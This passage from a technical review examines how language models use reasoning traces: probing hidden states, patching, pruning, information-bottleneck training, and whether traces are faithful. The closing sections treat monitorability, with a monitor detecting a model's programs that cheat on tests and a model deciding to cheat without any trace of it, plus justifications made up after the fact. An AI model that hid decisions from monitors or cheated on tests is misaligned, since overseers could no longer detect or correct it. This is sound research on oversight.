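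Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that defined usable information, compared twelve tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes one hidden vector through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer. They trained separate versions to predict the final answer, the following tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

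In one task, the model had to decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer as the model counted.

| Digits still to count | 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

When one digit is left, the model has written its running count, and the last digit is still available in the question. One simple step would give the answer, but the probe found no sign that the model took this step before writing it in the trace. This matches the earlier parity example, in which usable information appears all at once near the end.

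On easier questions about general knowledge, the probe could partly predict the final answer within the first few tokens. But the best early probe was less accurate than Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden chain of reasoning.

Probes trained to predict later text also worked only a short distance ahead. Their top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two positions. Accuracy then generally declined, staying higher for longer only in tasks with a rigid format. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found a similar decline in ordinary text. Its linear probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guesses based on how common each token is.

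The length probes show how a probe can seem to reveal a plan where there is none. They predicted the length of the reasoning well in the digit-counting task, where it is roughly proportional to the length of the question, so a probe can succeed using only the question's length. They failed in a task about finding a path through a network, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path instead.

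### The final answer or the next word

Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its hidden vector must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe may therefore detect a candidate that the model is about to mention and then reject. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated information about the next candidate mentioned from information about the final answer. They gave models an artificial task with several candidates and took the hidden vector at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, using only cases where the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe on these vectors to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

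| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states only just before the model wrote it. Readout accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

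Han and colleagues tested whether the final-answer probe was too weak by adding an artificial answer signal to the hidden vectors. With the signal at one tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this form, but the network may represent the answer differently.

Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with probes that read the whole trace so far, at positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final one. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The first probe could predict the final answer even before the model had written any option letter. It had learned to predict the model's own answer (O) rather than the correct one (A). On the 102 questions that the model got wrong,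 it predicted O 80% of the time and A 12% of the time.

Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed together. They tried to vary them separately, but the next-mention probes did not train reliably on the artificial task.

Han and colleagues also tested for causal effects by replacing the vector before one candidate's name with the vector before another's. The model then mentioned the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position in the same trace. This is largely expected, because that vector has to determine the next word. There was little sign that the replacement affected the final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. They consider this test exploratory.

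### Why an early answer need not be settled

A probe that predicts the output better than chance may still leave much uncertainty about it. Suppose the probe correctly estimates that the model has an 80% chance of choosing one of four options, with the remaining 20% split equally among the other three. The uncertainty about the output has fallen from 2 bits to 1.04, and the model will still choose a different option one time in five.

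Boppana and colleagues give an example with a question about Python code. After DeepSeek-R1 had discussed each option, the probe predicted with 90% confidence an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. The probe could therefore easily decode an answer that was not yet the model's final one.

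A probe might also succeed by using features of the question that make one answer likely, even if the model hasn't computed that answer yet. If the model always picks its most probable token, a powerful enough probe could even predict the answer at the first token by doing the reasoning itself. How early the answer can be read therefore depends on the probe as well as the model.

Showing that an early signal influences the choice requires an intervention. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool. A linear probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they steered the hidden vectors along the direction associated with the choice, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The direction therefore affects the choice, but steering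 doesn't show that the choice was already final, because later reasoning could still have changed it.

### Moving hidden states into a run without reasoning

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to test how hidden vectors from a reasoning run affect a run without written reasoning. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B twice on each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied one hidden vector from the reasoning run into the same layer at the last position of the answer-only prompt and let the model continue.

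Llama answered 84.6% of the problems correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without it. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including 205 of the 211 where the written reasoning had led to a wrong answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

The 99.5% figure is generous because a 200-token trace gives about 3,200 combinations of token and layer to try in Llama, and only someone who knows the answer can tell which patch worked. For the wrong traces, the median share of successful patches was 8%. Some successes also did not depend on the vector's content. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful vectors with random ones of the same magnitude, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

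The text that followed a patch also suggests a different explanation, because many patched models wrote out a solution despite the instruction to give only a number. The table shows how often this happened in Llama and how often the result was right. It omits outputs with no usable answer.

| Text after the patch | Share, vectors from the first quarter of the trace | Share, vectors from the last quarter | Correct overall |
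|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One shortened step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only a final answer, it did little better than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. Most successful patches therefore seem to have worked by making the model reason in writing again, with the question still in its context.

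In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model must work out how long 720 grams will last. The original trace left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. Patching the vector of the word "need", near the start of that trace, made the model write a new solution that included all three cats and gave 2 days. To have this effect, the vector only had to contain something that led the model to work through the problem, not the answer itself. Vectors from reasoning about an unrelated question would be a better control than random ones, because they could also trigger written reasoning but would contain nothing about this problem.

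The locations of successful patches fit this explanation. Vectors from verbs succeeded 42% of the time in Llama and 47% in Qwen, while vectors from numbers used in calculations succeeded only 13% and 12% of the time. If the vectors mainly supplied finished results, we would expect those from numbers to succeed more often. Success also fell from 34% in the first quarter of Llama's traces to 22% in the last, although the calculations were more complete by then. Patches worked best in the middle and late layers, peaking at layer 17 of 32 in Llama and at the last layer in Qwen.

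Some evidence suggests that later vectors carry the answer itself. When Llama gave only a final answer, it was right 9.1% of the time with vectors from the first quarter of the trace and 15.3% with vectors from the last. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, which left little room for new reasoning, vectors from the last quarter also led to the most solved problems, but only after they had tried at least 50 combinations of position and layer. These results show only that a vector can help in another run, and the original run may not have used it the same way.

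## When reasoning helps and how much of it is needed

The explanations so far trace the benefit of reasoning to the limits of a given model on a given kind of question. They lead to five predictions that experiments can test:

- A trace helps when the answer depends on more serial steps, or on more parts of the question at once, than one forward pass can handle.
- It helps when the model learned the necessary facts separately and never learned the direct connection between question and answer.
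- In both cases, it helps only if the model's individual steps are reliable enough.
- It adds little when the model can already read the answer from the question in one pass, or when the question leaves the answer open and no tool supplies what is missing.
- It lowers accuracy when errors in the sampled steps cost more than the steps gain.

The last three predictions depend on how well the model does without a trace. Suppose a trace has ten steps, any error ruins the answer and the model never corrects itself. If each step is right with probability r, reasoning succeeds with probability r¹⁰. Reasoning then helps a model that answers 5% of the questions correctly without a trace if r is above 74%, but it helps a model that already answers 95% correctly only if r is above 99.5%. The same value of r can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

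### Results by type of task

A 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning worked well on tasks with mathematical symbols but brought only limited improvements on questions of knowledge and common sense. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of this pattern. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine datasets, with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics, less in logic and least on questions of common sense.

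They then graded each question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly without reasoning. Reasoning added little on the easiest questions (success rates above 80%) and sometimes lowered accuracy, but it helped a great deal on the hardest (below 10%). For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the mathematics problems were hard in this sense and most of the commonsense questions were easy, so difficulty could explain why reasoning helped more in some subjects than in others.

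This result fits the predictions, but it is partly inevitable because difficulty was graded by the model's direct answers. If reasoning led to the right answer on 70% of questions at every level, it would raise accuracy by at least 60 points on the hardest questions and lower it by at least 10 on the easiest. A stricter test would define difficulty independently of the model's direct answers, for example by the number of serial steps a question requires.

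In more recent reasoning models, the benefit of reasoning doesn't divide so neatly by subject. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models' answers after normal thinking and after skipping the thinking section.

| Model | Questions | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 92.4% | 88.5% |
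| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 79.1% | 62.1% |
| QwQ-32B | College medicine | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| QwQ-32B | High school history | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | College medicine | 61.7% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | High school history | 61.7% | 47.8% |

Thinking makes no difference to QwQ-32B's performance on the easy mathematics problems in GSM8K, but it helps a lot on competition problems. The smaller DeepSeek model gains 14 points on history, far more than QwQ-32B gains on MATH-500. The benefit therefore depends on how hard a question is for the particular model, not just on whether it involves mathematics. The history result would fit the second prediction if the small model had learned the relevant facts but not the connections between them, though nobody has checked its training data for this.

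The comparison probably understates what written steps contribute. A model that skips the thinking section can still write steps in its final response, and the paper's token counts cover only the thinking. This is probably how QwQ-32B solved 62% of the AIME problems without the thinking section. He et al. found a much larger loss on the same competition when they replaced Qwen3-32B's trace with filler.

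### Traces for writing code

Jin and colleagues varied who wrote the trace. They gave six coding models tasks from six Python benchmarks, either with no trace or with one of four kinds:

- The model's own reasoning, which it wrote when told to think step by step.
- A plan by GPT-5-Mini, which split the task into ordered subtasks.
- A template, in which GPT-5-Mini described the program's sequences, branches and loops.
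- A long trace by DeepSeek-R1, with self-correction.

The table gives the average percentage of programs that passed all tests.

| Coding model | No trace | Own reasoning | Plan | Template | DeepSeek-R1 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.7 | 43.6 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
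| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.5 | 45.7 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.3 |

Traces from other models raised the overall average by 2.5 to 4.4 points, less than the 5–12% that Jin and colleagues report in their summary. The weakest models gained the most. But these traces may contain facts that the coding model lacked, so only self-written traces can show whether a model benefits from its own computation. Self-written traces lowered the average for all six models.

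Jin and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and attributed the losses to faulty steps and needless restrictions on the solution. The largest drop was on BigCodeBench, a set of realistic tasks that require calling many library functions, where both Qwen3 models fell from 31.8% to 14.2%. Identical scores from models of different sizes are odd, so a fault in extracting code from the longer responses may have contributed to the drop.

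Difficulty mattered here too. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's own reasoning raised its score from 9% to 22% on MHPP, a set of hard problems written by hand, but lowered it from 57% to 51% on MBPP, a set of entry-level tasks. This fits the break-even calculation, although the larger Qwen models' own reasoning lowered their scores on MHPP as well.

In a second test with twelve programming languages, DeepSeek-R1's traces raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 55% to 77%. All three kinds of outside trace lowered GPT-5's average by 1.5 to 2.2 points, while its own reasoning raised it by 0.6. A weaker model's trace adds little useful information for a strong model and can still lead it to wrong answers. Trace quality also mattered when the form stayed the same. Templates filled in by GPT-5-Mini led to scores 7.5 points higher than templates filled in by a 7-billion-parameter model.

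Jin and colleagues expected the benefit of plans to vary with a programming language's type system. Plans improved scores by 6.8 points in statically typed languages such as Java, where the kind of value each variable can hold is fixed in advance, and by 5.3 points in dynamically typed ones such as Python. The researchers explain that static types leave less uncertainty about the code, which plans can exploit. But they explain the larger gains on hard benchmarks by saying that reasoning helps when there is more uncertainty. Because their account allows both directions, neither result confirms it. Without a reasoning trace, the models also scored about the same on the two groups of languages (71% and 72%), so there is little sign that static typing made the tasks easier.

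DeepSeek-R1's traces were 2,000 to 7,000 tokens long per problem and the plans only 200 to 700, but scores on the Python tasks were less than one point higher with the long traces. Jin and colleagues conclude that plans carry more information per token. However, two traces with equal information can lead to different numbers of passed tests if the coding model uses one more effectively than the other.

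### Does the trace contain something the question lacks?

Li, Cao and colleagues tried to measure information more directly. They define the information gain of a trace as

H(Z) − H(Z|Q)

Li, Cao and colleagues estimate each entropy by adding up −p log p over the tokens of the trace, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. They do this once without the question in the context and once with it. The result was lowest for mathematics, where reasoning helped most, and highest for common sense, where it helped least. They conclude that reasoning is more effective when the trace provides information that is not in the problem.

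This formula does not include the answer. H(Z) − H(Z|Q) is I(Q;Z), the information that the trace and the question share, and a low value means only that knowing the question does little to help predict the trace. In the parity example, the useful step x₁ XOR x₂ shares 1 bit with the question and a random digit shares none, so by the reasoning of Li, Cao and colleagues, the random digit would supply more additional information.

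The estimate also weights tokens by their probability twice. Entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens a model might write, so for the tokens it did write, one should add up −log p. Multiplying by p again makes improbable tokens count for almost nothing. The following table compares the two calculations for a single token, in bits.

| Probability without the question | Probability with the question | Fall in surprisal | Gain by the formula |
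|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 5.21 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 6.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.45 |

The second row could describe a number in a worked solution, which is hard to guess without the question and nearly certain with it. The question provides 6.57 bits about this token, but the formula gives zero. The third row could describe an ordinary word in an answer about everyday life. Mathematical traces contain many numbers like the one in the second row, so they may score low because they depend closely on the question, which is the opposite of what Li, Cao and colleagues conclude.

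When comparing subjects, they also take a low score as a sign that the trace is useful, but within logic problems they take it as a sign that the trace missed something in the question.

A separate method avoids these problems but does not measure information in Shannon's sense. It estimates how strongly each part of the trace influences the answer's probability, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. On GSM8K, the influence rose towards the end of the trace, while on a commonsense dataset it stayed almost flat. One would expect this if mathematical traces build up to a result, but a trace that merely states its answer in the last line could produce the same rise.

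### Evenness of information

Information can also vary from step to step. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, people communicate efficiently by spreading information evenly over an utterance. Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, asked whether correct reasoning traces spread information more evenly than wrong ones. For each step, they averaged the surprisal of its tokens under the model that wrote it. They rescaled these averages so that the lowest step in a trace was 0 and the highest was 1, and calculated their variance.

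They report that the direction of the relationship depends on the training method. They associate correct answers with even traces in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, at least at one size, and with uneven traces in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the variance of correct traces minus that of wrong traces on 60 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Difference | Interpretation by Kalhan and colleagues |
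|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.029 | Reversed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.020 | Correct traces more even |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.003 | No clear relationship |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.001 | No clear relationship |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.013 | Correct traces less even |
| R1-Distill-7B | +0.014 | Correct traces less even |

These figures do not support the change of direction. Kalhan and colleagues define the difference so that a positive value means correct traces were less even, and it is positive for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled models. Correct traces were clearly more even only in the smallest model, which the researchers treat as an exception. They may have subtracted in the opposite order for one family, but nothing in the paper indicates this.

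The sizes of the differences are uncertain as well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, another of their tables lists the same accuracy on 60 problems but a difference of +0.002 instead of +0.020. The training methods also differ less than the labels "supervised" and "reinforcement learning" suggest, because DeepSeek produced the distilled models by supervised finetuning on solutions from its larger model.

Kalhan and colleagues also tried to change the density by inserting a corrective phrase whenever a Qwen2.5-3B trace became too uneven. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 8.3%, and they conclude that the natural pattern of density is essential to the reasoning. However, interrupting a model in the middle of a step could be just as harmful for other reasons, and they did not insert phrases at random points for comparison. Adding a hint before the question and changing the model's stored hidden vectors together raised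 accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 51.7% to 65.0%, or 8 more problems out of 60. The difference in density between correct and wrong traces was not statistically significant.

### Removing predictable steps

If a finished trace contains steps that the answer does not need, one could delete them. Li, Zhong and colleagues choose these steps by step entropy, the sum of the model's uncertainty over the tokens of a step. It measures how unpredictable a step was when the model wrote it. Let Z_j be one step, Z_<j the steps before it and R all the other steps, before and after. The information that the step adds about the model's output O is

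I(O;Z_j|Q,R) = H(Z_j|Q,R) − H(Z_j|Q,R,O)

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound:

I(O;Z_j|Q,R) ≤ H(Z_j|Q,R)

R includes the later steps. Knowing them can only lower the average uncertainty about Z_j, so the bound still holds without them:

I(O;Z_j|Q,R) ≤ H(Z_j|Q,Z_<j)

The right-hand side is the average step entropy. For example, if the model chooses between two equally likely versions of a step, that step can add at most 1 bit of information about the output. For a group of steps, the limit is the sum of their entropies.

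The bound applies to information about the model's output, not about the correct answer, and high entropy does not guarantee information about either. For example, a model that starts a sentence with "So" or "Thus" with equal probability adds 1 bit of entropy, but its output may be the same either way.

Low entropy does not make a step unnecessary either, because the bound assumes a reader with unlimited computation. In the earlier parity example, a model that makes no errors writes steps with zero entropy, yet the limited reader still needs them. Whether a model needs its predictable steps therefore has to be tested experimentally.

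Li, Zhong and colleagues replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a skip marker and had the model answer from what was left. In practice, they recommend dividing a step's entropy by its number of tokens, but the bound does not cover this per-token measure. The two measures can rank steps differently. A 40-token step with 0.1 bits per token has more total entropy (4 bits) than a 5-token step with 0.5 bits per token (2.5 bits), but less entropy per token.

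| Model | MATH-500, full → pruned | Tokens removed | AIME 2024, full → pruned | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 30% | 63.3% → 56.7% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.4% → 82.2% | 31% | 65.5% → 58.6% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% → 91.1% | 27% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% → 91.8% | 33% | 79.1% → 74.1% | 55% |

Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by at most about 2 points. On AIME 2024, three of the four models lost 5 to 7 points, while Qwen3-8B rose from 79.31% to 81.48%. That improvement may not be real. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, but these scores correspond to 23 correct out of 29 and 22 out of 27, so they may cover different sets of problems.

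In their main comparison, Li, Zhong and colleagues deleted the same share of reasoning steps in different ways on 50 problems. When they deleted the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held up until 80% of the steps were gone. It began to fall at 40% when they chose steps at random, and immediately when they deleted the highest-entropy steps first. But these methods also removed different amounts of text. On MATH-500, the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy were mostly short and made up only about 30% of the tokens. Deleting 80% of the steps at random removes about 80% of the text, and starting with high-entropy steps probably removes even more. Deleting the shortest steps first would have shown whether entropy matters beyond length.

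They made one comparison with equal numbers of tokens, between deleting whole steps and deleting the individual tokens with the lowest entropy. Deleting up to 40% of the tokens as whole steps did not reduce accuracy, but deleting individual tokens reduced it sharply once 20% were gone. A predictable token can still be necessary for understanding its step.

Deleting steps from a finished trace shows which steps the model needs to produce the answer, but it may also have needed the deleted steps to write the rest of the trace. Li, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a model can leave steps out from the start by training DeepSeek-R1-7B on pruned traces and then with reinforcement learning. Its traces became 35% shorter on MATH-500 and 57% shorter on AIME 2024, while accuracy fell by 3 and 6 points respectively. But when the reward covered only correctness and the share of skipped steps, the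 model wrote longer traces, probably padded with skip markers, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51%.

### Traces as an information bottleneck

Pruning decides after the fact which steps to keep. Other researchers build the trade-off into training with the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. It looks for a representation Z of some input that keeps what is informative about a target and discards the rest. Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, apply it to a trace by minimising

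I(Q;Z) − β I(Z;A)

The first term penalises a trace for depending on details of the question, such as the names in a word problem. The second rewards information about the correct answer, and β sets its weight.

For a question with one correct answer, the ideal bottleneck is the answer itself, because it contains all the information about A and nothing else about the question. A trace that stated the answer immediately would therefore be optimal, even if no model could produce it without intermediate steps. The objective has no term for the computation that requires those steps.

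Neither term is practical to compute, so Lei and colleagues derive a substitute. They assume that H(Z), the overall variety of traces, stays constant during training. This leaves a quantity to minimise at each token z_t:

β H(z_t|Q,z_<t,A) − H(z_t|Q,z_<t)

The idea is that important tokens should be uncertain before the answer is known and certain afterwards. But I(A;Z|Q) is zero, so knowing A does not change the uncertainty about the next token, and its entropy is the same with or without the answer. With β = 2, the value Lei and colleagues use, the expression reduces to the token's ordinary entropy, and minimising it would make the model more certain everywhere. The two entropies can differ only if one shows the model the answer and has it write again, which is a different process from the one that produced the trace.

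Lei and colleagues consider such extra runs too slow and use an approximation. Reinforcement learning algorithms already calculate an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better it is than the alternatives. They add a bonus to the training objective:

α × Σ (advantage of z_t) × (entropy at z_t)

The bonus encourages the model to stay uncertain at tokens that lead to success and to become more certain at tokens that lead to failure. In DAPO, one of the two algorithms tested, every token in a response has the same advantage, so the bonus cannot single out important tokens.

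They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics questions. On three sets of competition problems, the bonus raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 33.7% with the algorithm PPO and from 40.6% to 42.7% with DAPO. Rewarding entropy equally at all tokens lowered accuracy with both algorithms. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which favours lucky results, but averages over the ten best checkpoints show similar gains. The bonus seems to help a little, but this is weak evidence for the bottleneck theory because the final formula is so far from the original objective.

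### Conditioning on the question

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, argue that the classical bottleneck does not suit transformers. As they describe it, the classical method assumes that the trace is the only channel from question to answer. A transformer's attention can still reach the question when the model answers, so the answer depends on both. They therefore treat the question as side information that is always available, and maximise

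I(A;Z|Q) − β I(Q;Z)

A trace now earns credit only for what it adds to the question.

Their argument is right for the model's output O but not for the correct answer A, the target they specify. The classical method requires that the trace add no information about the target once the input is known. Attention can break this condition for O, because O may depend on the trace in ways the input alone doesn't determine. The condition still holds for A, so the first term of their objective is zero for every trace.

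Training works because it replaces this term with a lower bound, the average log probability that the model gives to the correct answer after the trace. The bound is at most zero, which it reaches when the model always gives the correct answer a probability of 1. Raising the bound increases usable information. In the experiments, the bound becomes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

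For the second term, they use a separate language model that has not seen the question. The cost of a trace is its total surprisal under this model:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × Σ −log q(z_t|z_<t)

At their milder setting, β is 0.00005, so the penalty for a trace with a total surprisal of 5,000 nats is a quarter of the reward for a correct answer. An ordinary length penalty is the special case in which q gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so each token in the trace adds the same amount to the penalty.

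Massoli and colleagues trained four small reasoning models in this way. The table gives average accuracy and trace length on five mathematics benchmarks. The stronger setting is the one that shortened the traces most.

| Model | Before | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8%, 6,747 tokens | 46.3%, 5,101 tokens | 44.7%, 3,370 tokens |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8%, 16,961 tokens | 46.1%, 15,737 tokens | 44.7%, 13,602 tokens |
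| DLER-1.5B | 43.7%, 2,799 tokens | 45.0%, 2,621 tokens | 42.2%, 1,705 tokens |
| DLER-7B | 54.4%, 2,468 tokens | 54.5%, 2,076 tokens | 52.9%, 1,640 tokens |

DeepScaleR could thus halve its traces with almost no loss of accuracy, while the two DLER models, whose traces were already short, lost 1.5 points when their traces shrank by 34% to 39%. This fits Wang and Reid's finding that longer versions of the same reasoning add little for most models. For tasks such as counting, the lower bounds on the number of tokens needed imply that compression must eventually reduce accuracy on long inputs.

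The gains at the milder setting may come partly from additional training rather than from shorter traces, so a comparison with models given the same kind of training with a plain length penalty is more informative. At nearly equal trace lengths, the surprisal penalty raised accuracy by 3.9 points more than the length penalty did for DeepScaleR, and by 1.6 points more for DLER-1.5B. Shorter traces also help when response length is capped. With at most 2,000 tokens per response, the compressed DLER-1.5B solved 21% of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, compared with 11% for the original.

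It is less clear why the surprisal penalty works better. Massoli and colleagues found 39% to 50% fewer markers of redundancy per token with it than with a plain length penalty. The surprisal penalty would be expected to leave more filler in the trace, because it is smallest for predictable phrases and largest for surprising tokens such as numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, delete predictable steps and keep surprising ones. One possible reason for the result is that the model used to compute the penalty is not given the question. Details repeated from the question and abrupt changes of direction are then heavily penalized, although both may have been predictable to the reasoning model itself.

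## Whether the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer

Developers of medical, legal and driving systems often present a model's trace as an explanation of its decision. But a trace can improve an answer without explaining it. Three properties need to be kept apart:

- Dependence means that a different trace would lead to a different output.
- Predictability means that someone who reads the trace can tell what the output will be, or whether it has a certain property. Researchers who want to detect misconduct call this monitorability.
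- Faithfulness means that the trace, read for its ordinary meaning, describes the computation that produced the output.

A model could record one bit of information in its reasoning trace by choosing between "so" and "thus". Its output would then depend on the trace, but a reader who didn't know what the choice meant couldn't predict the output from it. Even a reader who can predict the output perfectly may be wrong about how the model arrived at it, because the model may state its answer in the trace and then make up reasons for it.

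*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria for a faithful trace. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning given. The trace must be complete, naming every critical cause, and its steps should be sound. The paper calls soundness "not a strict requirement" but then includes it among criteria that are "jointly necessary". It makes more sense to leave soundness out, because when a model reasons badly, a faithful trace has to include the errors.

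### What mutual information says about dependence

For a given question, a model draws the trace token by token, computes the output's probabilities from the question and the trace, and then draws the output with new random numbers. Its hidden vectors are determined by the text so far. Once the question is fixed, the random draws behind the trace can therefore affect the output only through the written tokens. If an experimenter forced the model to continue from a particular trace z, the output would have the same probabilities as when the model happened to write z itself:

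P(O | Q, trace forced to be z) = P(O | Q, Z = z)

A positive I(O;Z|Q) thus means that the sampled tokens influence the output for at least some questions. This follows only if the question is held fixed, because across many questions, traces about triangles would go with answers about triangles even if the model ignored its traces.

Positive mutual information doesn't show that the tokens' ordinary meaning matters, because renaming the tokens leaves mutual information unchanged. For example, a trace that always describes the opposite of what the program does is as informative as an accurate one.

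I(O;Z|Q) can also be zero when the model uses the trace. A good model answers 9 to the cafeteria problem every time, however it words the steps, so the output has no entropy and I(O;Z|Q) is 0 bits. The trace may still be an accurate account of the calculation. If an experimenter changed the intermediate result from 3 to 5, the model might well answer 11.

Now suppose someone asks a model which of two equally good candidates to hire. The model names one at random at the start of its trace, writes a paragraph in that person's favour and recommends them. I(O;Z|Q) is 1 bit, the most it could be. If only the name determines the recommendation, the argument is decoration. With N for the name and J for the justification, the chain rule gives

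I(O;Z|Q) = I(O;N|Q) + I(O;J|Q,N) = 1 + 0

This seems to single out the name, but the same bit can be divided the other way:

I(O;Z|Q) = I(O;J|Q) + I(O;N|Q,J) = 1 + 0

The justification also shows which candidate it supports, so a model that used only the justification would produce the same numbers as one that used the name. An experimenter can distinguish the two models only by editing the trace so that the name and the justification point to different candidates.

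I(O;Z|Q) is also 0 bits when a model always takes the most probable token, because the question then determines the trace.

| What the model does | Information the trace adds about the output | Would an edited trace change the output? | Does the trace describe the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0 bits | Possibly | Possibly |
| Names one of two answers at random, then justifies it | 1 bit | Yes, if the edit changes the name | No, because the argument played no part |
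| Always takes the most probable token | 0 bits | Possibly | Possibly |

Anwar and colleagues state that I(O;Z|Q) must be positive whenever a task requires a trace. The first and last rows are exceptions. A model may need its trace to keep track of a hundred cup moves, but if it always gets them right, its output for a given question doesn't vary and the value is zero. The results in *Ceiling of a Task* require the trace for such problems to contain the serial work, but they don't require it to be in a form that a person could read.

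### How much a trace can help a monitor

The main theory of predictability also comes from Anwar and colleagues. Let T be a property of the output that someone wants to monitor, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. T depends on the output and possibly on the question. An ideal monitor knows the true probabilities of T given whatever it reads, and guesses the most probable value. The uplift δ is the increase in its accuracy when it reads the trace as well as the question. Anwar and colleagues prove that

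0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(T;Z|Q))

with information in nats. If the trace carries 0.02 nats about cheating, the uplift is at most √0.04 = 0.2, for example from 70% to 90%. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a given amount of information can shift a set of probabilities.

The bound in the proof can be halved. The proof limits the change in a single probability to the sum of the absolute changes in all of them, but because probabilities add up to one, no single probability can change by more than half that sum. The uplift is therefore at most √(I(T;Z|Q)/2), which is 0.1 for 0.02 nats. Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, and any trace lets the monitor guess correctly 70% of the time. The trace then carries 0.082 nats. The original bound allows an uplift of 0.41, while the tighter one allows 0.20, which is almost exactly the true value.

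Dependence between trace and output is necessary for any uplift but not sufficient, because the information can concern something else:

I(O;Z|Q) = I(T;Z|Q) + I(O;Z|Q,T)

For example, a model may choose at random in its trace whether a program will use a loop or recursion, so the trace carries 1 bit about the output. If the model decides whether to cheat only when it writes the program, the trace carries 0 bits about cheating, and reading it doesn't help the monitor detect cheating.

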